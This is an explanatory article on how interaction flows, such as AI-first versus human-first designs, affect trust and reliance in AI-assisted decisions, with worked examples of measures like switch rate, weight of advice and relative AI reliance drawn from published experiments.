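# Interaction flows as experimental factors: how the design of human-AI interaction affects trust

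## What is an interaction flow, and why vary it in an experiment?

An interaction flow is the order of steps by which a person and an AI system reach a decision. The term comes up in research on AI-assisted decision making, where a program recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, such as which treatment to give a patient or whom to hire. Some researchers call it a "decision workflow" instead. Two systems that give identical recommendations can have different flows if one shows the recommendation from the start and the other shows it only after the person has recorded an answer. Researchers vary the flow to test whether it changes how much people trust the AI, whether they follow its recommendations, and whether they are right to follow them.

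### One decision, four flows

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether university students were likely to drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra help to the students who needed it most. For each student, participants saw a table of grades and credits from the first two semesters, family background, tuition and debt. They judged 15 students, and an AI system recommended an answer for each one, correctly in 11 cases. The researchers chose this accuracy deliberately and scripted the AI's answers in the first round, because simple models scored above 95% on the task and would have produced hardly any bad advice to study.

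In a survey of 83 papers, *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) found four ways to present a recommendation like this one. In the simplest, the AI-first flow, the adviser sees the student's record and the recommendation together and then decides once. This flow was used in 46 papers. Another 6 used an on-request flow, where the adviser sees only the record unless she asks for the recommendation. In 3 papers, participants received a first recommendation without asking and could then request further recommendations or more information. Another 14 used a human-first flow, where the adviser records her own answer, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final decision, which may differ from her first.

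The counts add up to 69, not 83, because Vereschak and colleagues took them only from the papers with quantitative measures. There were about 65 of those, so a few papers presumably appear under more than one flow. The search covered the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, up to January 2021, and did not include trials in medical journals.

The flows go by different names. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first", Spillner and colleagues use "one-step" and "two-step", and others prefer "concurrent" and "sequential". *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, criticizes the field's lack of a common vocabulary and introduces another term, "AI-follow", for the human-first flow.

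Hardly any of the papers in the 2021 survey gave a reason for their choice of flow. The exceptions were the 14 human-first papers, which used that flow to see whether and when participants changed their minds. That is a good reason, since observing a change of mind requires a record of the first answer. But a flow that suits the researcher may poorly represent the system people will actually use. Vereschak and colleagues point out that in real life a recommendation rarely arrives after the decision. In all seven papers in their corpus that studied working prototypes, the recommendation appeared immediately.

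Later counts depend heavily on which studies they include. The 2025 review split its articles into 131 interaction sequences and found the AI-first pattern in 67 and the human-first pattern in 28. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a newer and smaller review, reports a human-first protocol in 20 of 22 studies and an AI-first one in only 4, with some studies using both. Selection probably explains much of this apparent shift in research practice. Raees and Papangelis included only studies that objectively measured whether people followed the right advice, and recording participants' initial answers makes this easier to measure.

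### The four choices that make up a flow

Each flow in the 2021 survey combines smaller design choices, which a designer could in principle make separately.

The most obvious difference between interaction flows is who answers first. The adviser either commits to a view of the student before seeing the recommendation, or sees the recommendation before forming a view.

A designer must also decide whether advice appears automatically. It can appear every time, only when the person asks, or only when a rule is met, such as when the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Advice given on request is not always optional. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* lists 14 sequences in which the AI's solution appeared only on request, and in 11 of these the request was a required step.

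Flows also differ in the order in which they present information. A recommendation may come with reasons, a confidence figure or the underlying evidence, and these can appear before the recommendation, with it or after it. The same review found supporting information alongside the AI's answer in 81% of AI-first sequences and 68% of human-first ones. Some systems make no recommendation. One tool in the review labels a patient's risk of gestational diabetes as low or high, and the health professional decides what to do.

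The last choice is who acts by default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing. A university could let its system enrol every at-risk student in tutoring unless an adviser objects, or it could have the system wait for the adviser's approval. The 2021 survey by Vereschak and colleagues doesn't cover this choice, because it included only papers in which the participant made the final decision. The choice matters more as people hand whole tasks to AI agents. No default suits everyone, even for a routine task like scheduling appointments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want from such agents across nine kinds of task. A wish for the AI to carry out the work autonomously appeared in 76.8% of the responses about appointment scheduling, but one participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate times and then "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

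### Treating the flow as a factor

Vereschak and colleagues concluded that the effect of the flow on trust remained unclear. They advised researchers to consider alternative flows before settling on one. They also proposed studying flows as factors and finding out how far a result from one flow holds in another.

A factor is something an experimenter deliberately varies to see what effect it has, and each setting of the factor is a condition. If the flow is the factor, AI-first and human-first could be its two conditions, with the same students, recommendations and error rate in both. If the experimenter assigns participants to the flows at random, a reliable difference in trust between the groups is evidence that the flow caused it. An experimenter who gives everyone the same flow and varies something else, such as the AI's accuracy, can't learn how the flow affects trust.

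In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one condition. In a within-subjects design, the same people go through several conditions, which takes fewer participants but lets experience in one condition affect behavior in the next. This could be a serious problem when comparing flows. An adviser who has just judged 15 students by writing down her own answer first may keep forming her own answer first even when the next screen shows the recommendation immediately, so the second condition would no longer test an AI-first flow. Vereschak and colleagues consider between-subjects designs especially appropriate where such learning effects are likely. If a between-subjects design isn't possible, they suggest leaving more time between conditions, for instance two to five days. Between-subjects designs need more participants, however. The median study in their corpus had 48, which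 leaves 24 per group when comparing two flows.

Many researchers vary two factors at once. In their first round, Spillner and colleagues tested four conditions by showing participants either the AI-first or the human-first version, with or without coloured highlights on the data behind the recommendation. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes a simulated course-advising session with six conditions. The human advisor either made errors or did not, and the AI was absent, came in when the advisor called it, or checked the work automatically. Each of the 157 participants did the task once, under one condition. The researchers calculated that they needed 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the two factors.

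An interaction effect (unrelated to interaction flows) occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Suppose that explanations raise trust by one point on a seven-point scale when the recommendation appears at once (AI-first), but lower it by one point when people answer first (human-first). Averaged over both flows, explanations would seem to have no effect. A researcher who tested only one flow would correctly report the effect in that flow but miss the opposite effect in the other.

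The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether findings carry over from one flow to another. If the flow interacts with explanations, accuracy or the user's expertise, a result from a single flow may hold only for that flow. Four years after the survey, Spillner and colleagues still called the effect of the choice of workflow on decision-making "not entirely clear".

A further complication, which may not have a clean solution, is that the human-first flow is both a treatment and a measurement. Asking participants for a first answer reveals what they thought before seeing the advice, but it also makes them form an opinion at that point, which they might not otherwise have done. Spillner and colleagues ask how anyone could know that a first choice existed "without forcing participants to make it".

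### Trust and its neighbours

An experiment that measures trust as its outcome needs to define it, but only 22 of the 83 papers in the 2021 survey did. Ten of those used the definition from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of trust between people and machines by the engineers Lee and See. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

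Vereschak and colleagues break trust into three elements and illustrate them with a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment may fail or do harm. The patient also has positive expectations, believing that a bad outcome is unlikely. Finally, trust is an attitude, a way of feeling about the doctor's advice that may not show in the patient's behavior.

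Without vulnerability, a person has confidence rather than trust. For example, a patient with a mild illness can take a harmless pill on a doctor's advice with little or no trust in the doctor. This complicates experiments, because participants who lose nothing by a wrong answer may not be able to trust the AI at all, and twelve studies in the survey put nothing at stake.

Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person follows a recommendation. A patient may trust a doctor but be unable to afford the treatment, or may take it without trust because there is no alternative. Lee and See give a similar example for machines, in which an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. The word "reliance" can mislead because its meaning varies. In their discussion of measures, Vereschak and colleagues use "compliance" for following a recommendation and "reliance"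 for asking for one, but they swap the two elsewhere in the same article. Raees and Papangelis use "reliance" to mean the observable act of accepting or rejecting advice.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party. A patient can judge a doctor trustworthy from the diplomas on the wall without taking any risk, and still not trust that doctor to treat a particular illness.

People outside the research field seem to make similar distinctions. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions. The interviewees named vulnerability and positive expectations as preconditions of trust and added one of their own, task complexity. The practitioners also distinguished trust from trustworthiness and from behaviour. The sample was small and some interviewees were found through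 colleagues and friends, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See explain why flows should not be ranked simply by how much trust they produce: people can trust automation too much as well as too little. Their cases predate the current wave of AI. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

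The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also call for good resolution, meaning that differences in capability produce clear differences in trust. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. The errors in behaviour that correspond to overtrust and distrust are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one.

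In the dropout task, the amount of trust an adviser places in the AI does not by itself determine how accurate the adviser is. The AI is right about 11 of the 15 students. In a laboratory pilot, people working without it judged just under 70% of students correctly, or about 10 out of 15. An adviser who accepted every recommendation would get one more student right than that, but would also adopt all four of the AI's mistakes. Two advisers who each agreed with the AI on 11 students, a rate that matches its accuracy, could still get very different results. One might accept the 11 correct recommendations and reject the four wrong ones, judging every student correctly, while the other might accept all four wrong ones and seven correct ones, judging only seven students correctly.

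## How can trust be measured when the flow limits what can be recorded?

Trust is an attitude, so an experimenter cannot observe it directly. Researchers either ask people about their trust or observe how people use the AI's recommendations. Questions work in any flow, because people can fill in a rating scale whether they answered first or saw the advice first. Behavioural measures depend on the flow, because some compare a person's answers before and after the advice, and an AI-first flow never collects the answer before the advice.

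### Asking people how much they trust the AI

In the 2021 survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 56 of the 66 papers with quantitative measures used questionnaires, while 25 used logs of behaviour. The simplest questionnaire, used in 24 papers, is a single question, such as how much the participant trusted the algorithm's predictions. It takes seconds to answer but is a crude measure of an attitude with several elements. It also can't show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows whether 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale matches an AI that is right 80% of the time.

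The other 32 papers used scales with several items. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four items, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", though the second is strictly about trustworthiness. Researchers usually check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The four items reached 0.89, but items can vary together while measuring something other than trust.

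The scales are based on different definitions of trust. Madsen's Human-Computer Trust scale is used with a definition of trust as confidence in an AI's recommendations and willingness to act on them. This definition leaves out vulnerability, so by the standard of Vereschak and colleagues it describes confidence rather than trust. The scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), usually called Trust in Automation, covers both vulnerability and positive expectations. It was among the most popular scales in the survey, used in 11 of the 32 papers. Five of its items are about distrust, and researchers normally reverse the scores on these and add them to the rest, as if distrust were simply the absence of trust.

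Trust and distrust seem to be separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people observe and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and the answers fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, rather than one. An interaction flow could make people more suspicious of individual recommendations without making them think less of the system, and a single total score would not separate these two effects.

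Comparing results across experiments is even harder. Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different questionnaires in the 32 papers. In 19 of the papers, researchers changed the wording or dropped items, and none validated the changed version.

The flow affects questionnaires in one respect, their timing. Many researchers ask about trust only once, at the end, which gives them one score per person and no data on individual decisions. Others ask after every decision, which shows how trust rises and falls but adds a step to the flow under study. In an on-request flow, a participant who never asks for advice rates an AI whose recommendations she has not seen.

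### Agreement and switching

The most common behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Researchers can calculate it in any flow, as long as the person saw a recommendation. In an on-request flow, they can also record how often people ask for advice. If asking takes time or money, they can check whether people asked when the advice was worth it.

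The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Measuring it requires a record of the person's first answer to show which cases began as disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance itself as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. Under this definition, a person who already agreed with the AI has neither relied on it nor declined to.

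Suppose two advisers, A and B, each judge 100 students in a human-first flow. A's first answer matches the AI's in 70 cases, and A switches in 10 of the 30 disagreements. B's first answer matches in 50 cases, and B switches in 30 of the 50 disagreements.

| | First answer matches the AI | Disagreements | Switches | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 70 | 30 | 10 | 80% | 33% |
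| Adviser B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 60% |

Both advisers' final answers agree with the AI's 80% of the time, but B switches to the AI's answer nearly twice as often as A after initially disagreeing. If the same final answers had come from an AI-first flow, the experimenter would have recorded only the 80% agreement rate and concluded that A and B treat the AI alike.

The problem is one of algebra. If m is the share of cases in which the person would have matched the AI anyway, and s is the switch rate, then:

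agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s

An AI-first flow records the agreement rate on the left-hand side of the formula, but not the two unknowns on the right, which are the switch rate and how often the person would have matched the AI without seeing its answer. With an agreement rate of 80%, the switch rate could be zero if the person would have matched the AI in 80 of 100 cases anyway, or 80% if they would have matched it in none. The formula assumes that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer, which is nearly always true in practice.

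Only three of the 14 human-first papers in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues calculated a switch rate, although this flow allows it. Some researchers have tried measures that need no answers from participants, such as heart rate variability and skin conductance, reasoning that people feel less stress when they trust a system. None of the surveyed papers that tried these two measures found a relationship with trust.

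### How far an answer moves

Switching is all or nothing. If people answer on a numerical scale, researchers can measure partial movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A doctor puts the chance that a skin lesion is malignant at 70%, sees the AI's estimate of 83%, and moves to 76.5%. She has moved 6.5 of the 13 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes can produce extreme values. A doctor who starts at 82% and moves to 85% after seeing advice of 83% would score 3.

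Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used this measure with 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it misclassify 5 of the 24 images. They cut off the weight of advice at −1 and 1 to deal with extreme values.

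On average, the doctors moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice (a weight of advice of about 0.1). They moved slightly further when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

### Following wrong advice and being misled by it

The weight of advice measures how much influence the AI had, but not whether that influence was good. To judge that, researchers need to know which recommendations were correct. The usual approach counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, and a wrong final answer after right advice as underreliance. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. This approach can be used in any flow.

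Unfortunately, it also blames the AI for mistakes that people would have made alone. The dermatologists' results show how much this matters, because Küper and colleagues published the counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. (They scored a slider left near the middle as wrong.)

| AI's advice | Doctor's first answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
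|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the doctors' final answers were wrong in 625 of them. In 543 of those 625 cases, the doctor was already wrong before seeing the advice, so the AI could have misled doctors only in the other 82. On the traditional view, however, all 625 count as overreliance, a rate of 56%.

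An overreliance score therefore needs a baseline, the error rate on the same cases without AI. Here the baseline comes from the doctors' first answers, which were wrong in 49% of these cases. Their answers after the bad advice were wrong in 56%, so the advice added about 7 percentage points of error. In an AI-first flow, the baseline would have to come from a separate group who judged the same cases without AI.

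The traditional score for underreliance misleads in the opposite direction, because it includes cases the doctors had already judged correctly. When the AI was right, their final answers were wrong only 30% of the time, which looks like reasonable use of good advice, but most of the correct answers came from those cases. They fixed 139 of the 1,384 errors that the AI's advice could have fixed.

Schemmer and colleagues designed two ratios to avoid both distortions. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI started out both right or both wrong, and divide up the rest:

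- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the final answer is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the final answer is right.

When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%.

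Neither ratio means much alone. A person who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. Some changes to a system only make people switch more or less often, which raises one ratio and lowers the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals were very wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss, so it's hard to say which effect was larger.

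"Overreliance" has no fixed formula. Wrong advice overturned 82 of 569 initially right answers, or 14%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same 82 cases by all initial disagreements. If a disagreement is any case in which only one of the two, the doctor or the AI, was right, the rate is 82 out of 1,953, or 4%. The same doctors' decisions can therefore yield an overreliance rate of 56%, 14% or 4%, and a reader who compares two papers without checking the denominators may be comparing different measures.

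### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct, because a person deciding whether to follow the AI doesn't know the answer yet. If the AI is usually right when the two disagree, following it is sensible, even though the person will sometimes accept wrong advice.

In the 1,953 cases where either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both, the AI was right 71% of the time. A dermatologist who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by always switching to the AI's answer. She would have scored 0% on relative self-reliance but been more accurate than her colleagues. The dermatologists actually switched in 11% of these cases. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while the AI alone was right 79% of the time.

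Schemmer and colleagues have a condition that captures this trade-off. A person working with an AI beats the AI alone only if the right answers they keep against wrong advice outnumber the right recommendations they turn down:

relative self-reliance × (cases with a right first answer and wrong advice) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

For the dermatologists, the left side is 487 and the right side is 1,245. The condition assumes that nothing changes in cases where the person and the AI already agreed.

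Guo and colleagues prefer to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the two answers as well as possible. They split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. In symbols, let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rm the best possible score for someone who switches exactly as often as the participants did, and B the participants' actual score. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the better of the AI alone and the human alone. Then:

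reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

Adviser B from the earlier example switched in 30 of 50 disagreements. Suppose that the AI was right in 30 of those 50, and that an ideal adviser could have told which ones. B then switched exactly the right number of times and has no reliance loss. But if only 18 of B's 30 switches were to right answers, B accepted 12 wrong recommendations and rejected 12 right ones, all of which counts as discrimination loss. (Signal detection theory, from psychology, makes a similar separation.)

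Designers need to know whether people follow an AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions, because the two problems need different fixes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and others, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations had led to overreliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them generally more sceptical would not have helped much. The main analysis assumes an ideal decision-maker with the benefit of hindsight, which exaggerates what a real person could achieve, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

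### What this means for products that show advice at once

All of these newer measures use a first answer. The table shows which measures each flow allows, based on the scheme of Vereschak and colleagues with the newer measures added.

| Flow | What the system can record | Measures it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Recommendation, final answer | Agreement rate, overall and for right and wrong advice |
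| AI-first with further advice on request | The same, plus each further request | Agreement rate; how much more advice people seek before accepting or rejecting |
| On-request | Whether the person asked, any recommendation, final answer | Request rate; agreement rate when the person asked |
| Human-first | First answer, recommendation, final answer | Agreement rate, switch rate, weight of advice, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance |
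| Conditional, with advice only after a disagreement | First answer, any recommendation, final answer | The same as human-first |

Researchers who want to study appropriate reliance therefore have a strong reason to choose a human-first flow, which helps explain why 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used one. Two of those 20 also used an AI-first flow, and the remaining two studies used only an AI-first flow. So nearly all the review's evidence on whether people follow the right advice comes from people who answered before seeing the AI's advice.

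Results from experiments in which people answer first may not apply to a product that shows its answer immediately. Suppose a company cites an experiment in which people resisted 70% of wrong recommendations. If the participants had already committed to an answer, the figure measures resistance under a condition that the company's users never face. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that answering first anchored their participants to their own opinions and reduced relative AI reliance. If so, human-first experiments understate how readily users of such a product would follow its advice, including when it is wrong. Most participants were also unlike professional users, since 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay participants or crowd workers.

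Researchers can estimate an average switch rate without asking participants for a first answer. One way is to have a second group judge the same cases without AI. If that group matches the AI's answers 70% of the time and the AI-first group matches them 80% of the time, the formula above gives an average switch rate of (80 − 70) / (100 − 70), or 33%. This is only a group average, and can't distinguish adviser A from adviser B. It also assumes that people rarely abandon an answer they share with the AI. That assumption held up very well among the dermatologists. When doctor and AI were initially both right or both wrong, the final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in just 9 of 3,399 cases.

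Researchers can also collect the first answers earlier. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which participants predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, then repeat the predictions with the AI's recommendations. The second round can look like the real product, although participants may remember their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on decisions that people made without AI, and using it to estimate each participant's unaided answer. They regard this as an approximation too.

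### How well reported trust predicts reliance

The dermatologist study suggests that these difficulties can't be avoided by using a questionnaire instead of measuring behaviour. After the 24 images, the doctors filled in a five-item trust scale with statements such as "I believe in the system". Doctors who reported more trust gave the AI's advice more weight. The relationship was statistically clear, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in that weight.

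Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance. These figures appear to be wrong. The test statistics printed next to them correspond to about 5.9% and 4.4% of the variance, and the published figures are close to the correlations, which are the square roots of those values.

A 5.8% share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found in the dropout task. The true link may be somewhat stronger than the dermatologists' figure, because nearly all of them hardly moved towards the AI, which left little variation for trust to explain.

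*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between what people said about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice, though this still explains only 18% of the variance. One likely reason the correlation is higher is that the study measured "subjective reliance", and people probably predict their own reliance better when asked about relying than when asked about trust.

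Reliance can also change while reported trust stays about the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in a human-first flow. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights of the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them.

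## Does trust change when people decide before they see the AI's answer?

Experiments with lay participants have found no significant overall difference in reported trust between people who see the AI's answer immediately and people who have to think or answer first. The evidence on reliance is more contradictory. Making people think first reduced overreliance in one well-known experiment, made no clear difference in another, and increased it in a third.

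### Why the order might matter

Researchers usually appeal to one of four mechanisms, which do not all predict the same results.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. In an AI-first flow, that is the AI's recommendation. An adviser who sees the word "dropout" beside a student's record may start from that prediction and consider only whether there is evidence against it. Anchoring should therefore make people agree with the AI more often in an AI-first flow, whether the AI is right or wrong. It might not change how much trust they report, because they may not notice its influence.

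Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found something similar in online shopping. They showed 278 people in the United States an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews themselves, varying which came first. The summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes swayed them more. This is only indirect evidence about the human-first flow, because the experiment compared two outside sources rather than the AI's answer and the participant's own.

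Commitment may make people reluctant to give up an answer once they have recorded it, so a human-first flow should lower the switch rate for good and bad advice alike. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered first and disagreed with the AI in 206 cases. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their first answer, compared with 35.9% when they were most confident. This link between confidence and switching remained after the researchers took into account whether the person and the AI were right. It shows that people tend to keep answers they are confident in, but not that recording an answer makes people keep it.

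Discounting means giving advice less weight than one's own opinion. Psychologists study it with a "judge-advisor system", in which one party gives advice and the other makes the decision. Raees and Papangelis list several reasons why people discount an AI's advice, including that they believe they can decide without help or that the advice is inferior. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites experiments in which people tolerated fewer errors from algorithms than from other people. Discounting can occur in any flow, but it is probably stronger when people already have their own answer. Unlike commitment, discounting involves a low opinion of the advice, so reported trust should fall along with reliance.

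Cognitive forcing is the most optimistic of the four. It draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People who get a recommendation with every case may stop examining the cases and rely on a rule of thumb, such as "the AI is usually right". A step that interrupts this habit should make them examine each case and catch more of the AI's mistakes, while still accepting its good advice. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) mentions that people who deliberate first may also reject more good advice.

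The table shows what each mechanism predicts when a designer replaces an AI-first flow with a human-first one.

| Mechanism | Accepting right advice | Accepting wrong advice | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Less often | Less often | No clear change |
| Commitment to one's own answer | Less often | Less often | No clear change |
| Discounting of advice | Less often | Less often | Lower |
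| Cognitive forcing | About as often | Less often | Depends on what people find when they check |

All four explanations predict less overreliance when people decide before seeing the AI's answer. To distinguish cognitive forcing from the other three, an experimenter has to look at correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Early comparisons

Green and Chen recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One group of 1,156 people estimated the chance that a criminal defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Another 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases on a scale from 0% to 100%.

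An algorithm made its own risk estimate for each case. It would rate a case that ended badly as riskier than one that didn't 66% of the time for defendants and 71% for loans. Each task had six conditions, including an AI-first flow, a human-first flow and one with no algorithm.

Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, based on a score for each prediction:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

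The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. The average scores were:

| Task | No algorithm | AI-first | Human-first, before advice | Human-first, after advice | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.823 |

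The human-first flow gave slightly better final predictions than the AI-first flow in both tasks. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. (Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.)

Most of the improvement over working without the algorithm appeared in participants' first answers, before they saw its advice on that case. These answers were almost as good as the AI-first group's final ones. Green and Chen attribute this to training, because participants had seen the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases and apparently learned from them. None of the four mechanisms includes this kind of learning. There is also no sign that answering first helped by making people resist the algorithm, since scores were higher in the conditions where participants matched its estimate more often.

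The measure closest to reported trust was a question about how accurate the algorithm seemed. Participants saw different cases, so the algorithm performed better for some than for others. In the human-first flow, people for whom it had performed better rated it as less accurate, in both tasks. In the AI-first flow, the ratings were not significantly related to its performance. Neither flow produced the good resolution that Lee and See call for.

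Participants showed less racial bias when they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimates. When they saw the estimates first, they departed from them in a way that favoured white defendants over black defendants by 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points when they answered first.

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared reliance in the two flows using a different task, sorting noisy images into 16 categories. Sixty people used an AI-first flow in one experiment, and 75 used a human-first flow in another. Each participant worked with one of three AI classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

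The AI-first group never recorded a first answer, so the researchers had to estimate how often these participants switched to the AI's answer. They had them classify some of the images without AI, and used the results to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty. They then used a statistical model to estimate what each person would have answered alone, and attributed any agreement with the AI beyond that to switching. The estimated switching was qualitatively similar to the switching observed in the human-first group.

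This suggests that the order makes little difference to reliance, but the method can't rule out anchoring. The model assumes that people in an AI-first flow form their own answer independently and then decide whether to switch. If the AI's answer shapes their view of the image from the start, the model counts that influence as switching too. Comparing two separate experiments also gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to the flows would.

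### Three ways to make people think first

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). On Mechanical Turk, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they were asked to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI suggested both. It identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly in 75% of the meals. In the others, it did not recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

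The researchers tested three designs meant to force people to think. The "update" design was a human-first flow. The "on demand" design was an on-request flow, chosen partly because people may resist unrequested advice that contradicts them. (Researchers have also tested on-request advice in face matching.) In the "wait" design, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The delay was meant to let participants form their own view, though nobody asked them to record it.

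The comparison groups used two AI-first designs. Both explained the AI's suggestions by listing the ingredients it had recognised and giving the carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity of each replacement. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Some participants had no AI. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12.

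When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrates, participants followed it 64% of the time in the AI-first designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also substantially increased the share who found the right ingredient, from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so wrong advice still made participants much less accurate in the forcing designs.

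The result was weaker for the whole decision, which included both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Overreliance was 30% in the AI-first designs and 26% in the forcing designs, but the difference was not significant.

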